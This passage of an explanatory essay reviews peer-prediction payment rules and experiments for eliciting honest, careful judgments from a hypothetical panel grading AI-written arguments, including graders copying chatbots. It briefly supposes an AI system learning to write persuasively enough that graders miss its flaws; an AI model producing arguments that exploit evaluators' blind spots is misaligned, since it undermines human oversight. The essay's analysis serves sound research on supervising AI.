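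For organisers who don't know the prior, Kong and Schoenebeck propose the *Disagreement Mechanism*, which asks for a verdict and a prediction, as the truth serum does. It pays each person for agreeing with people who seem to have the same information, but it pays the group as a whole for disagreement. People who have coordinated on a dishonest strategy know more about each other's reports, so each can earn more by agreeing. This reduces the group's disagreement and lowers everyone's total payment. Honesty pays strictly more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except for relabellings, which pay the same.

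The tie shouldn't worry a company much. Swapping takes as much reading as honesty and pays no more, so graders have no reason to organise it. If only half of them swap, everyone averages zero. If they all swap, the company could recover the honest verdicts by swapping them back once it noticed that graders had marked 80% of its arguments as "flawed".

### Shortcuts that everyone can see

Suppose every grader asks the same chatbot about each argument and submits its verdict. If the chatbot labels about 20% of the arguments "flawed", the graders' verdicts always match on the same argument and match on different arguments 68% of the time. The multi-task rule therefore gives them 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 points per argument, four times what honest graders get. At $25 per point, they earn $8 per argument for no work, while honest graders earn $2 for $2 worth of work.

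Graders who copy a chatbot's answers can score well even if the chatbot is a poor judge. If graders called an argument "flawed" whenever its word count was even, they would earn 0.50, because the penalty for chance agreement is smallest when both answers are equally common. The multi-task rule rewards any pattern that two graders share and that varies from one argument to the next, whether it comes from careful reading or from counting words.

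A chatbot's verdict and a word count are low-effort signals, which participants can observe without doing the work, and all of them can report the same thing. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) consider rules that rely only on participants' reports, work for any group of three or more, and don't require the organiser to know how the signals are distributed. They prove that for every such rule, there is a setting in which all participants are better off if they all report a low-effort signal than if they are all honest.

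The proof is short. Suppose a careful signal and an effortless one both follow the same statistical pattern, which can be that of any signal participants would report honestly under the rule. The organiser sees only the reports, so it can't tell which signal they came from and pays the same for both. Everyone therefore prefers the equilibrium in which they report the effortless signal. On the panel, an effortless signal with the same pattern as honest verdicts would also earn 0.08, and would save each grader $2.

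The theorem allows for honesty to pay best if all the available shortcuts are much noisier than careful reading, but shortcuts are usually less noisy. Everyone who counts the words gets the same number, while two careful graders give different verdicts on 48% of flawed arguments. Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several rules on three million peer assessments from online courses and found a related problem. Peers disagreed so often that effort added relatively little to pay under any of the rules.

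The theorem doesn't cover the original peer-prediction rule, because under that rule the organiser knows the prior. Graders can still do better by coordinating, averaging 0.91 if they all copy the chatbot, compared with 0.85 if they are honest.

Random matching, which the ESP Game used, limits what a small group can gain. Suppose some of the graders share a useless answer sheet, everyone else is honest, and the company pairs graders at random under the multi-task rule. Members of the group profit only when the company pairs them with each other. At $50 per point, sharing the sheet pays better than reading once the group exceeds a tenth of the panel. Larger payments raise this threshold, but never above a fifth. At $25 per point, where honest pay barely covers the effort, even the smallest group does better by sharing the sheet.

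Random matching does nothing about a shortcut that everybody finds separately. For graders today, the obvious one is a chatbot.

### Graders who copy a chatbot

A grader can profit from copying a chatbot that has some skill, even if no other grader copies it. Suppose the chatbot catches 40% of flaws and raises a false alarm on 15% of sound arguments, which makes it clearly worse than a careful grader. Under the multi-task rule, a lone copier among honest graders still earns 0.04 points per argument without doing any work, or $1 at $25 per point. If the chatbot were as accurate as a careful grader, she would earn the full $2. With the weaker chatbot, the company would have to double the payment to $50 per point to make reading as worthwhile as copying, given the effort reading takes.

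The temptation is real. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite a 2023 study which reported that as many as 40% of workers on Mechanical Turk used language models to cheat on a summarising task. Software that detects machine-written prose is no help when the answer is a tick in a box. Zhang and colleagues therefore adapt correlated agreement so that it rewards only the agreement that a language model can't account for:

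1. The company asks a language model for its own verdict on each argument.
2. It sorts the arguments into those the model called "flawed" and those it called "sound".
3. It scores the graders by correlated agreement within each group separately.
4. It averages the results, giving each group weight in proportion to its size.

If graders copy exactly the verdicts that the company obtained, they all give the same answer throughout each group. They then agree on different arguments as often as on the same one, so their score falls from 0.32 to zero. Honest graders still earn 0.08 if the chatbot is useless. If the chatbot is as accurate as the graders and its errors are independent of theirs, honest graders earn 0.06, because some of their agreement can be predicted from its verdicts.

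In practice, a copier's chatbot won't give exactly the same verdicts as the company's. Zhang and colleagues prove two results for this case. The first assumes that the company's verdicts explain nearly all of the connection between copied answers and the truth, and between different copiers' answers. Then no strategy beats honesty by more than a small margin, even one that mixes careful reading with copying. The second makes the weaker assumption that, once the company allows for its own verdicts, honest people's answers are more closely related to each other than copied answers are to each other or to honest ones. Then honesty still beats simple cheating, in which people copy or guess on some questions and answer the rest honestly.

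The researchers tested these assumptions with five language models and two collections of human judgments: ratings of 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic, and 10,461 comparisons of two AI-written answers to the same prompt. The stronger assumption failed because even separate runs of the same model remained related after the adjustment. The weaker assumption generally held when the company and the copier used the same model. When they used different models, the copier often kept much of its advantage after the adjustment.

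To measure how well the score detects copying, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheats. Some copied GPT-4, others guessed at random, and others mostly gave the commonest answer. The table shows the chance that a real worker scores higher than a cheat, where 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin:

| Task | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | Correlated agreement, adjusted for GPT-4 |
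|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Comparing AI-written answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The adjustment made little difference for social media comments but a large one for comparing AI-written answers, the task closest to grading arguments. It also made the score more dependable on that task. Across random mixtures of cheats, the worst tenth of results for ordinary correlated agreement were at 0.43 or below, so in those cases it ranked cheats above real workers. With the adjustment, the cutoff for the worst tenth was 0.77. The company also doesn't need the model's verdict on every item, since verdicts on half of the questions were enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in nearly all the cases tested.

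These conditions favour the company, since both it and the cheats used GPT-4. A real company would have to guess which of many chatbots its graders use. The cheats were also simulated, and they weren't trying to avoid detection.

Graders could still defeat the adjustment by sharing the verdicts from a single chatbot run. Suppose the chatbot is useless and says "flawed" 20% of the time, and the company's own run agrees with the shared one on 88% of arguments. Within each of the company's groups, the shared verdicts still vary from argument to argument, and the graders always match each other. They earn about 0.195 per argument, more than twice as much as honest graders. The company can make the same kind of adjustment for length, topic or any other shortcut it has thought of, but the theorem still applies to shortcuts it hasn't thought of.

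Collusion would still be a problem if language models replaced the human graders. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models, but its theorems cover only a participant who deceives alone. The paper calls collusion a challenging problem that needs further research.

### Checking some of the answers

A company can also pay someone it trusts to judge a few of the arguments. Graders don't know which ones, so they can no longer count on a shortcut unrelated to quality to earn them money on every argument. Gao and colleagues compare two ways of using such spot checks. In both, the organiser scores a grader against the trusted verdict on the checked arguments. For the rest, one method pays her by a peer-prediction rule and the other pays her a flat amount.

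Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a peer-prediction rule requires more checks than a flat amount, even though it gives graders an extra reason to be honest. Their proof covers every rule they knew of that works without a known prior. With a flat amount, the organiser only has to persuade each grader separately that reading is worth the effort, and honesty is her best choice whatever the others do. With a peer-prediction rule, the checks also have to outweigh what graders could earn by coordinating on a signal that takes little effort to get.

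Suppose the trusted expert is always right, and the company pays $125 per point for agreeing with her more often than chance. An honest grader averages 0.16 points, or $20, on each checked argument, while a grader who copies a useless chatbot averages zero. If unchecked arguments pay a flat amount, checking one argument in ten is enough to cover $2 of effort per argument. If the company instead pays for unchecked arguments by the multi-task rule at $25 per point, copying earns $8 on each of them, and the company has to check about 31% of arguments before honest graders do better than a panel of copiers.

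The comparison covers only the number of checks. Gao and colleagues assume that the organiser doesn't care how much it pays out, which suits a teacher awarding marks better than a company spending money. They report that a flat-rate system of this kind worked well over three years in a large university class, where teaching assistants marked some of the work.

Spot checks work only if the trusted verdicts aren't systematically wrong and graders can predict them better by reading carefully than by taking the shortcut. A teaching assistant can usually provide such verdicts for student essays. But when the task is to judge a persuasive philosophical argument, the expert may miss the same flaw as the graders, and a grader who did find it would lose money by reporting it.

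## Do these payments make people more honest and careful in practice?

Everything so far assumes that participants know what a payment rule rewards and act on it. But in most experiments on the Bayesian truth serum, researchers tell participants only that honest answers earn more, without explaining the formula.

If these participants answer more honestly than a group on a flat fee, the payments may have changed their behaviour by rewarding honest answers, as the designers intended. The participants may instead have believed the announcement, in which case a meaningless formula would have worked just as well. Or the prospect of a score may have made the survey feel like a test, so people paid more attention whatever the score rewarded. A company that wants to use these payments needs to know which explanation is right. An announcement is easy to make, but graders who do the job for months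 may find out whether it is true.

Lehmann calls the announcement by itself the "intimidation method". He compares it to the bogus pipeline, in which psychologists get franker answers by telling people they are connected to a lie detector. In his view, most attempts to validate the truth serum have really tested the announcement.

### Recognising names that don't exist

Weaver and Prelec used a task that let them catch some untrue answers. They showed people names and terms from fields such as history, life sciences and philosophy, and asked which ones they recognised. They had invented a third of the items, so anyone who claimed to know one of those was lying, careless or mistaken. Everyone also predicted how many others would claim to recognise each item.

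The first experiment had 133 participants, in laboratories on two campuses. The truth serum group was told that a scoring method published in *Science* rewards honesty, and the top-scoring third won $25. A random third of the control group won the same amount. Half of the conditions also tempted people to lie by paying them a bonus of 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. In the second experiment, 117 students took part online. The truth serum group earned money for each item in proportion to the information score, and the bonus for claiming to recognise an item rose to 25 cents.

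| Share of items people claimed to recognise | Control | Bonus for claiming | Truth serum | Truth serum and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, real items | 58% | 71% | 57% | 57% |
| Experiment 1, invented items | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Experiment 2, real items | 58% | 77% | 54% | 56% |
| Experiment 2, invented items | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

The truth serum reduced false claims the most when people had a reason to lie. With the bonus, it cut them from 42% to 14% in the first experiment and from 55% to 16% in the second. Without the bonus, it cut them by 6 and 11 percentage points. In every truth serum group, claims about real items stayed within 4 percentage points of the control group's 58%, so people weren't just saying "no" to everything.

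Participants in the first experiment couldn't learn from their scores along the way because they saw them only at the end, so they were responding to the announcement and the prize that came with it. Some of the effect may also come from extra attention, since the truth serum groups spent 7 minutes 23 seconds on the survey and the others spent 6 minutes 28 seconds. The prize didn't follow the theory closely. Lehmann objects to paying only the top scorers, as many of these studies do, because a rule that gives honesty the highest score on average may not make it the best way to finish in the top third.

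In the second experiment, people saw after each item what both possible answers paid. Among those who faced both incentives, the rate of false claims fell by about 18 percentage points over the 60 items. The payments did reward honesty in this group, which averaged 35 cents per item, while anyone in it who claimed to recognise everything would have earned about 8 cents. People with the truth serum alone showed no such trend, perhaps because they had believed the announcement from the start.

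The truth serum made little difference for three of the invented items. In the truth serum group, 54% claimed to know the language term "interjunction", 43% the film *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy* and 36% the film *School for Dogs*, about the same as in the control group. Each closely resembles something real, and Weaver and Prelec think many people sincerely believed they knew it. These are shared errors of the kind that worries the grading company.

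### Payments without the announcement, and the reverse

Weaver and Prelec ran a third experiment to test the effect of the payments alone. The 27 participants were told nothing about honesty, only that their earnings would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants. After every item, each person saw a payment based on the final scores from the second experiment.

Over the whole survey, these people claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% for the second experiment's control group and 13% for its truth serum group. But their false claims became rarer as the survey went on. In the last quarter, they made fewer than either group, although only the difference from the control group was statistically significant.

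This is the clearest sign in these experiments that truth serum payments can change answers without any promise about honesty. The evidence is weak because it comes from 27 people and a comparison with groups from an earlier study. The scores were also fixed in advance, so participants were learning a payment schedule and did not need to guess what others would do.

The few graders on the panel who catch a persuasive flaw get a lower information score than those who miss it. If the company showed graders their scores after every argument, the best graders could learn to stop reporting such flaws.

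Frank and colleagues came close to testing the announcement alone in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017). Participants flipped coins and rolled dice, and earned extra for reporting heads and high numbers. As Lehmann describes it, one group was told that honest answers score best, another was told this and also saw its scores after each report, and a control group got neither. The announcement reduced exaggeration, and adding the scores made little further difference.

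People can't learn anything about others' answers from their own coin flip, just as they can't from their gender, so the truth serum gives them no reason to report the flip honestly. Closer attention can't have helped much either, because a coin is easy to read. The likely cause is therefore that people believed the announcement.

Asking people to swear an oath seems to improve honesty less than the truth serum does. In Weaver and Prelec's fourth experiment, 70 people in a laboratory each earned 15 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. Some signed an oath to tell the truth and received an additional flat payment, while the rest heard the announcement and received truth serum payments. The oath group claimed to know 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for the truth serum group. The oath may still have had some effect, because the experiment had no group without either treatment.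 The truth serum group also saw its scores during the task, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the announcement from that of the payments.

Lehmann also describes a 2011 experiment by Shaw and colleagues, in which ordinary people judged the quality of content under several payment schemes. Those who were told that honest answers would earn them more judged more accurately than those paid for accuracy under a proper scoring rule. What people believe about their pay may therefore matter more than the formula used to calculate it.

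### Confessions, donations and opinions

Researchers most want a truth serum for answers they can rarely check. This was true of *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012), in which John, Loewenstein and Prelec asked psychologists about ten dubious practices. For each practice, the psychologists said whether they had done it, then estimated what share of their colleagues had and what share of those would admit it. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the truth serum rewards truthful answers and gave them a link to Prelec's paper. Because the survey was anonymous, the payments went to charity.

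Lehmann reports that the announcement raised admissions slightly, and that a later study by van de Schoot and colleagues found a similar effect. People have little reason to confess to misconduct they haven't committed, so more admissions probably mean more honesty. But the third question shows that the researchers expected some of the guilty to lie, and the truth serum makes honesty the best strategy only when everyone else is honest. These results are therefore better evidence that the announcement works than that the scoring rule does.

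Hypothetical questions about donations offer a better check, because researchers can put the same question to another group with real money at stake. In Weaver and Prelec's fifth experiment, people voted on whether everyone in their group should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, an American public fund. After exclusions, 114 people remained, split among four groups:

| Group | Voted to donate |
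|---|---|
| The vote was binding | 44% |
| The vote was hypothetical | 76% |
| Hypothetical, with the truth serum | 47% |
| Hypothetical, with the truth serum and earlier practice | 50% |

The truth serum removed nearly all of the exaggeration. However, the truth serum groups heard the announcement and also had to predict how others would vote, which the hypothetical group did not have to do. Thinking about other people's votes might have made them more realistic about their own.

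The result also varies from study to study. In a similar 2010 experiment by Barrage and Lee, students voted on donating to public goods. According to Lehmann's summary, 40% voted to donate when the vote was real, 81% when it was hypothetical, and 66% when they were told that the truth serum rewards honesty. A warning that people tend to exaggerate in such votes worked just as well. The truth serum announcement affected only women and people who were new to experiments, so it may not work as well for a company whose graders do the work every week.

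When people have no reason to distort their answers, paying for honesty may change nothing. In *Incentives in surveys*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) asked people about their health, well-being and knowledge of languages. According to Lehmann, people paid through the truth serum gave the same answers as people paid a flat fee. The groups differed only when the researchers ticked one of the answers in advance, in which case the truth serum group was slightly less likely to leave it ticked. Nobody gains by lying in favour of a pre-ticked answer, so the truth serum seems to have made people more attentive.

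Surveys of philosophical opinions have had mixed results. Lehmann describes an experiment by Schoenegger in which telling people that honest answers score better changed the responses to four of seven questions. A follow-up by Schoenegger and Verheyen, with different questions, found no effect. Even in the first experiment, the changed answers were not necessarily more honest or careful.

### Paying people to look

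Graders who judge a stranger's argument usually have no reason to lie about it. The larger problem is getting them to read it. Baillon and colleagues tested their peer bet on this problem. They showed participants the payment rule instead of promising that honest answers would earn more.

In their first experiment, 210 students from the United States saw ten pairs of virtual boxes holding yellow and blue balls. In each pair, a coin flip had picked one box as the "actual" one, and participants had to guess which. They could first draw a ball from the actual box, but only if they counted the zeros in a grid of ones and zeros. One group earned a flat £3.25. Another earned that amount plus 20p for every right guess and minus 20p for every wrong one. The third group made peer bets. For example, if a person could expect 60% of the others to pick a box and 82% did, everyone who picked it won 22p.

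Many people who were paid a flat fee counted the zeros anyway. The peer bet raised the share of tasks on which people counted by 14 to 16 percentage points, and payment for accuracy raised it by 23. The peer bet estimate is rough, and the data fit any increase from about 5 to 27 points. Still, the peer bet seems to have produced about two-thirds as much extra effort as payment for accuracy, without using the right answers.

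There was no announcement, so an announcement can't explain this result. General alertness is also a less likely explanation, because the peer bet gave people a specific reason to draw a ball. A fourth group given a random bonus would have settled the question.

The reward for effort was small. Suppose one box held 80 yellow balls out of 100 and the other held 40. Drawing a ball would then raise the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 70%, which was worth about 8p if everyone else drew one too. People may have been willing to count zeros for 8p because it took little time. The whole experiment lasted about nine minutes.

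After drawing a ball, people usually picked the box it indicated, even when they were paid a flat fee. So the incentive payments increased effort but weren't needed for honesty. The grading company could hope for the same from graders who have no stake in the verdict.

The second experiment used questions whose answers the researchers could not check. In the autumn of 2020, Baillon and colleagues asked students in the United Kingdom whether they had been in eight situations that went against Covid-19 guidance, such as sharing a lift. Over two weeks, 642 people took part. One group earned a flat fee. A second group earned a flat fee and saw how many people had answered "true" the week before. A third group bet on whether the share answering "true" would be higher or lower than the week before.

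People who made peer bets said "true" more often than those on a flat fee when asked whether something had happened "at least once" in the past week. The gap was about 10 percentage points in the first week and 8 or 9 in the second. Showing people the previous week's figures without the bet had no clear effect, so the difference came from the bet. But when the researchers changed the wording to "at least twice", the bet made no difference. Baillon and colleagues suggest that people find a second lapse harder to excuse, so embarrassment outweighed the money.

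More admissions don't necessarily mean more honesty here. In the first week, the figure to beat came from a flat-fee survey that the researchers expected to understate the truth. A student who suspected the same could have profited by answering "true" regardless of what she had done. Similarly, a careful grader gains by inventing flaws when the company takes its announced rate from lazy colleagues. The second week's figure came from people who had made peer bets, so false admissions are a less likely explanation for that week's results, though they could still have played a part.

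Extra attention is also hard to isolate. In the first week, people who made peer bets took about 2.6 seconds longer per answer than those on a flat fee, who took around 6.4 seconds. In the second week, the bettors' times were close to those of people who only saw the earlier figures. The bettors may have spent some of the extra time reading the screen.

Two other studies used the Peer Truth Serum, which pays more for matching on a rarer answer. Radanovic and colleagues applied a version of it to peer grading in a real class, and Timko and colleagues (2023) used it in a survey of online workers. Lehmann says both found small but significant improvements in data quality. The researchers explained the rule's basic features, but it isn't clear how well participants understood them, so the gains could have come from the payments or from how they interpreted the explanation.

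### Predicting another group's median

In 2021, Karger and colleagues proposed *reciprocal scoring*, which is much easier to explain. The organiser divides people into groups and asks each group for estimates. A group earns more the closer its median estimate is to another group's median. A single person who knows something unusual would barely move her group's median, so coordinating on a simple answer is arguably harder for groups than for two people.

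Lehmann describes the trial in which Karger and colleagues tested the idea. They recruited 1,284 people online, gave them ten forecasting tasks and randomly assigned each person to one of three payment schemes. The first paid a flat fee, the second paid for accuracy, and the third paid for predicting the forecasts of *superforecasters*, a separately recruited group of highly skilled forecasters. The researchers used examples to explain the general idea of each scheme.

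People in both incentive groups forecast significantly more accurately than those on a flat fee. Those who predicted the superforecasters did slightly worse than those whose pay depended on accuracy, but the difference wasn't significant, and they spent as much time and consulted as many sources as the accuracy group. Because participants did research, the trial is more relevant to graders than a survey about familiar names. The announcement again played no part, since the researchers told people to predict the superforecasters. The incentive probably worked by making people pay more attention, since those who expect a reward for a good prediction have a reason to look things up.

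The choice of reference group is a problem because the superforecasters earned money for accuracy, which gave participants good reason to treat their forecasts as a stand-in for the truth. Two ordinary groups predicting each other would not have the same reason to trust each other's forecasts.

On the grading panel, suppose each grader earns a quadratic score for predicting another large group's median probability that an argument is flawed. If the others state what they believe, their median is 0.6 on a flawed argument, because most of them saw the flaw, and 0.1 on a sound one. A grader who saw a flaw isn't sure which case she is in, so her best prediction is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40. If the others make the same adjustment, she has to adjust again:

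| What the other group does | Best prediction after seeing a flaw | Best prediction after seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| States its honest beliefs (0.60 or 0.10) | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Makes the prediction in the row above | 0.30 | 0.175 |
| Makes the prediction in the row above | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Continues without end | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Each round of reasoning halves the gap between the reports of graders who saw a flaw and those who didn't. If both groups follow the reasoning to its end, everyone reports the base rate and nobody needs to read the work being graded. Real people would probably stop after a step or two, so the method might work better than this suggests. The trial couldn't show how far two ordinary groups would take this reasoning, because superforecasters who are paid for accuracy have no reason to adjust their reports at all. If the reference group were always right, a grader's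 best prediction of its answer would be her own belief, as it is with an answer key.

In a second study, Karger and colleagues had two teams of experienced forecasters predict each other's estimates of how various policies would affect Covid-19 deaths. The teams reached similar estimates, but nobody can observe the policies' true effects, so the study demonstrates the procedure but doesn't test its accuracy.

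Even an excellent reference group wouldn't help with a flaw that most of its members miss. If only one careful grader in ten catches a persuasive flaw, the group's median is 0.1. A grader who is certain the argument fails but knows few others will notice still does best by writing 0.1.

### Should participants see the formula?

*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) found that showing people exactly how a scoring rule pays can make them less honest. Participants reported the probability that a hidden urn was red rather than blue. They were paid by the lottery form of the quadratic rule, in which the score is the chance of winning a prize, here $8.

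The participants, students in Pittsburgh, knew the chance that the urn was red, for instance eight in ten, and only had to repeat it. Everyone was told that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. Some also saw the exact chances of winning for every possible report, and some of those students had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. Each version had about 60 participants.

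| What participants saw | False reports | False reports when the odds weren't 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact chances of winning | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The exact chances and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No numbers | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Seeing the numbers tempted people to hedge. Suppose someone knows that red has an 80% chance but reports 70%. Her chance of winning falls by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and rises by 15 if it is blue, so her overall chance falls only from 84% to 83%. Several participants said they had reported close to 50% because that gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it was. In another version, people learned the numbers gradually from feedback, and false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

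Every group in this experiment had the same payments and heard the same announcement, so the difference came from seeing the numbers. Seeing the numbers can also affect a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, using the same scoring rule to measure confidence. They reproduced the original finding that men were more overconfident than women when participants did not see the numbers, but the gender difference disappeared when they did.

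This is a concern for the company if it asks graders for probabilities. A grader who puts the chance of a flaw at 0.6 can report 0.5 and receive 0.75 whether or not there is a flaw, giving up only 0.01 on average. Graders who can only tick "flawed" or "sound" have no middle answer to choose, so a plain verdict should be less vulnerable. Peer betting also asks for a choice between two answers, and its formula is a simple difference. That may be why Baillon and colleagues got more effort even though they showed participants the formula. However, they didn't compare it with a version that hid the formula, and Danz and colleagues didn't test any rule that compares people with their peers.

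Hiding the formula also has drawbacks. Lehmann points out that if people don't understand what a rule rewards, it can affect them only through an announcement that they have to take on trust. With a truth serum, the announcement is true only if others are honest and the other assumptions hold, and the organiser can't guarantee either.

Weaver and Prelec's first experiment shows that honesty does not always earn the highest score. They calculated truth serum scores for a group that had been paid a bonus for claiming to know items, without the truth serum. Because so many in this group answered dishonestly, claiming to know an invented item would have scored +0.23 on average, and denying it +0.08. Lehmann gives another example, from a study in which experts forecast energy prices. For oil in Australia, predicting a rise of 11% to 25% or of 51% or more earned a high score, but predicting anything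 in between earned a negative score, so an expert who expected a rise of 40% would have been penalized for reporting it honestly.

Explaining the payments in full also carries a risk. Players in the 2014 coordination experiment knew exactly what each combination of answers paid, and many used that knowledge to stop being honest. Weaver and Prelec likewise suspect that a full explanation would confuse people or encourage them to game the system.

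For a panel of graders, a sensible compromise is to describe in plain words what earns more, leave out the table of payments, and give the full rule to anyone who asks. Danz and colleagues did this in the version without numbers, and only one of the 60 participants asked for the details. The plain description has to be true, so "You earn more when your verdict is more common than colleagues predicted" is a safer promise than "honesty always pays".

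### From quick tasks to long arguments

After reviewing more than 25 mechanisms, Lehmann concluded in 2024 that the evidence for their effectiveness was sparse and generally weak, and that he couldn't yet recommend them for science, policy or business. He thinks the announcement improves accuracy slightly but reliably. He also argues that the mechanisms should be compared with simply asking people, which often works well enough, and that payments may weaken an expert's own motivation to answer carefully.

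Part of the weakness comes from how researchers test the rules. Many calculate scores for old forecasts and check whether accurate forecasters score higher. Lehmann considers this no evidence about incentives, because the forecasters were never paid under the rule and might have behaved differently if they were. In other studies, the participants knew too little about the subject. Some did no better than chance, so they would have had little knowledge to report even with a perfect incentive.

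The 2025 paper on peer betting doesn't overturn his conclusion. He had already reviewed its box experiment, which appeared in a 2022 working paper, and praised it for showing that incentives without an answer key can lead people to gather information. The Covid-19 survey adds a practical use and a useful control group, but nobody can tell how many of the extra admissions were true.

None of these tasks is much like judging a long argument. People in Weaver and Prelec's first experiment spent about six seconds on each item. Counting zeros takes effort, but anyone can do it, and the ball that follows is easy to interpret. Peer grading in a class and judging content quality are closer to a grader's work, and the forecasting trial is closer in that it required research. But none of the tasks required people to find a hidden mistake in a chain of philosophical reasoning.

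Graders can also choose how carefully to read. In the box experiment, a participant either drew a ball or didn't, and Baillon and colleagues leave finer degrees of effort to future research. Suppose skimming takes effort worth 50 cents to a grader and catches 40% of flaws, while careful reading takes effort worth $2 and catches 60%, with the same rate of false alarms. Under the multi-task rule at $25 per point, with careful peers, skimming earns $1.20 per argument and careful reading earns $2. After subtracting effort, she comes out 70 cents ahead if she skims and breaks even if she reads carefully. The company would have to pay about $47 per point before careful reading became the better choice, so a payment large enough to get people to skim may still be too small to get them to read carefully.

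## Can the method find the right answer when most graders are wrong?

Even if the payments work perfectly, and every grader reads carefully and reports what she found, the company still has to decide whether each argument is sound, and the majority can be wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that more people give than the group predicted, called the *surprisingly popular* answer.

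The organiser asks the same two questions as for the truth serum and compares the same two numbers, but uses them to pick an answer rather than to set pay. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than the group predicted. According to Prelec, 67% of people in one test said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, while the group's average prediction was 77%. "Yes" was less popular than predicted, so the rule picks "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. When the question was whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, 64% said yes and the group had predicted 59%, so the rule picks the majority's answer, which is correct.

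### A flaw that most graders miss

On the original panel, 60% of careful graders catch a flaw, so a majority vote already catches it. Suppose the AI system learns to write more persuasively. One argument in five is still flawed, but a careful grader now catches a flaw with probability 0.4 and wrongly flags a sound argument with probability 0.05. The majority of a large panel will then rate every argument "sound", including the flawed ones, because about 60% of graders miss each flaw.

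A grader who sees a flaw now thinks there is a 0.67 chance that it is real, so she expects 0.67 × 40% + 0.33 × 5% = 28% of the panel to say "flawed". A grader who sees nothing wrong puts the chance of a flaw at 0.14 and expects 10% to say "flawed".

| | Share who say "flawed" | Average prediction | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is flawed | 40% | 17% | "Flawed" |
| The argument is sound | 5% | 11% | "Sound" |

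The rule gets both cases right. A grader who found the flaw expects others to miss it, and predicts that 72% of the panel will say "sound". A grader who missed the flaw doesn't know there was one to find, and predicts 90%. Both groups therefore expect fewer objections than the actual 40%, which makes objections surprisingly common.

Giving more weight to confident graders would strengthen the wrong majority, because those who say "sound" are 86% sure on average and those who say "flawed" are only 67% sure.

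In effect, the rule lowers the share of objections needed to reject an argument from 50% to 12%, the overall rate of "flawed" verdicts on this panel. A company that knew this rate could skip the predictions and compare each argument's verdicts with the rate directly. The predictions are useful when the expected rate differs between arguments in ways that graders can see and the company can't, for instance because some topics always attract objections.

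The rule also works fairly well on a small panel. With ten graders, two objections are enough to reject an argument. The company would then catch 95% of the flawed arguments and wrongly reject 9% of the sound ones. If it required a majority to object, it would catch only 17% of the flawed ones.

### The theorem

Prelec and colleagues imagine two possible worlds, one in which each answer is true. Everyone knows how the votes would split in each world, but nobody is certain which world is real. Each person gets private evidence, independent of other people's once the world is fixed, and votes for an answer if its probability passes a cutoff shared by everyone. They prove that the average prediction of the correct answer's share of the vote will be too low unless everyone votes for it.

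The proof has two steps. First, an answer gets more votes in the world where it is true than in the world where it is false. People who vote for an answer give it a higher probability than people who vote against it, and by Bayes' rule this can happen only if votes for it are more common when it is true.

Second, each person's prediction is an average of the two possible splits, weighted by how likely she thinks each world is. On the panel, a grader who gives probability *p* to a flaw predicts that the share of "flawed" verdicts will be

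0.40*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*).

Whatever *p* is, her prediction is between 5% and 40%. If the argument is flawed, the actual share is 40%, so the average prediction is too low as long as some graders are unsure. If the argument is sound, the actual share is 5%, and the average prediction is too high.

The theorem assumes an unlimited number of ideal reasoners, but the second step can still work when graders reason less carefully. Suppose graders ignore the possibility they think less likely, so those who saw a flaw predict 40% and the others predict 5%. The average prediction is then 19% for a flawed argument and just under 7% for a sound one. The rule still picks the right answer in both cases, though the margin on sound arguments is thin. Graders who find the prediction too hard may just write 50%, which pulls the result towards the majority's answer. On a flawed argument, about 70% of the panel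 would have to do this before the rule failed.

Prelec and colleagues also prove that votes and confidence can't settle the question without predictions, even with an unlimited number of ideal voters. Their example uses simplified versions of the two questions about capitals:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
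| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Any method that uses only the first three rows must give the same answer to both questions, so it gets one of them wrong. The predictions differ because the voters' shared knowledge is different for each question. Everyone has heard of Philadelphia, so a yes vote is likely even if it isn't the capital.

With three or more answers, several can be more popular than predicted. Prelec and colleagues have a version of the rule for this case, which uses each voting group's predictions separately. It requires that people who vote for an answer think it more likely to be correct than anyone else does. Suppose graders choose between "sound", "weak" and "flawed", and those who vote "weak" think "weak" is 55% likely and "flawed" 45% likely. If those who vote "flawed" think it is only 40% likely, the condition fails, and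 the rule picks "weak" when the argument is flawed.

### Flaws that the rule misses

The first step of the proof fails if graders are no more likely to object to a flawed argument than to a sound one, as with the earlier flaws that only one careful grader in ten caught. The votes and predictions then look the same for both kinds of argument, so no rule can recover the truth from them.

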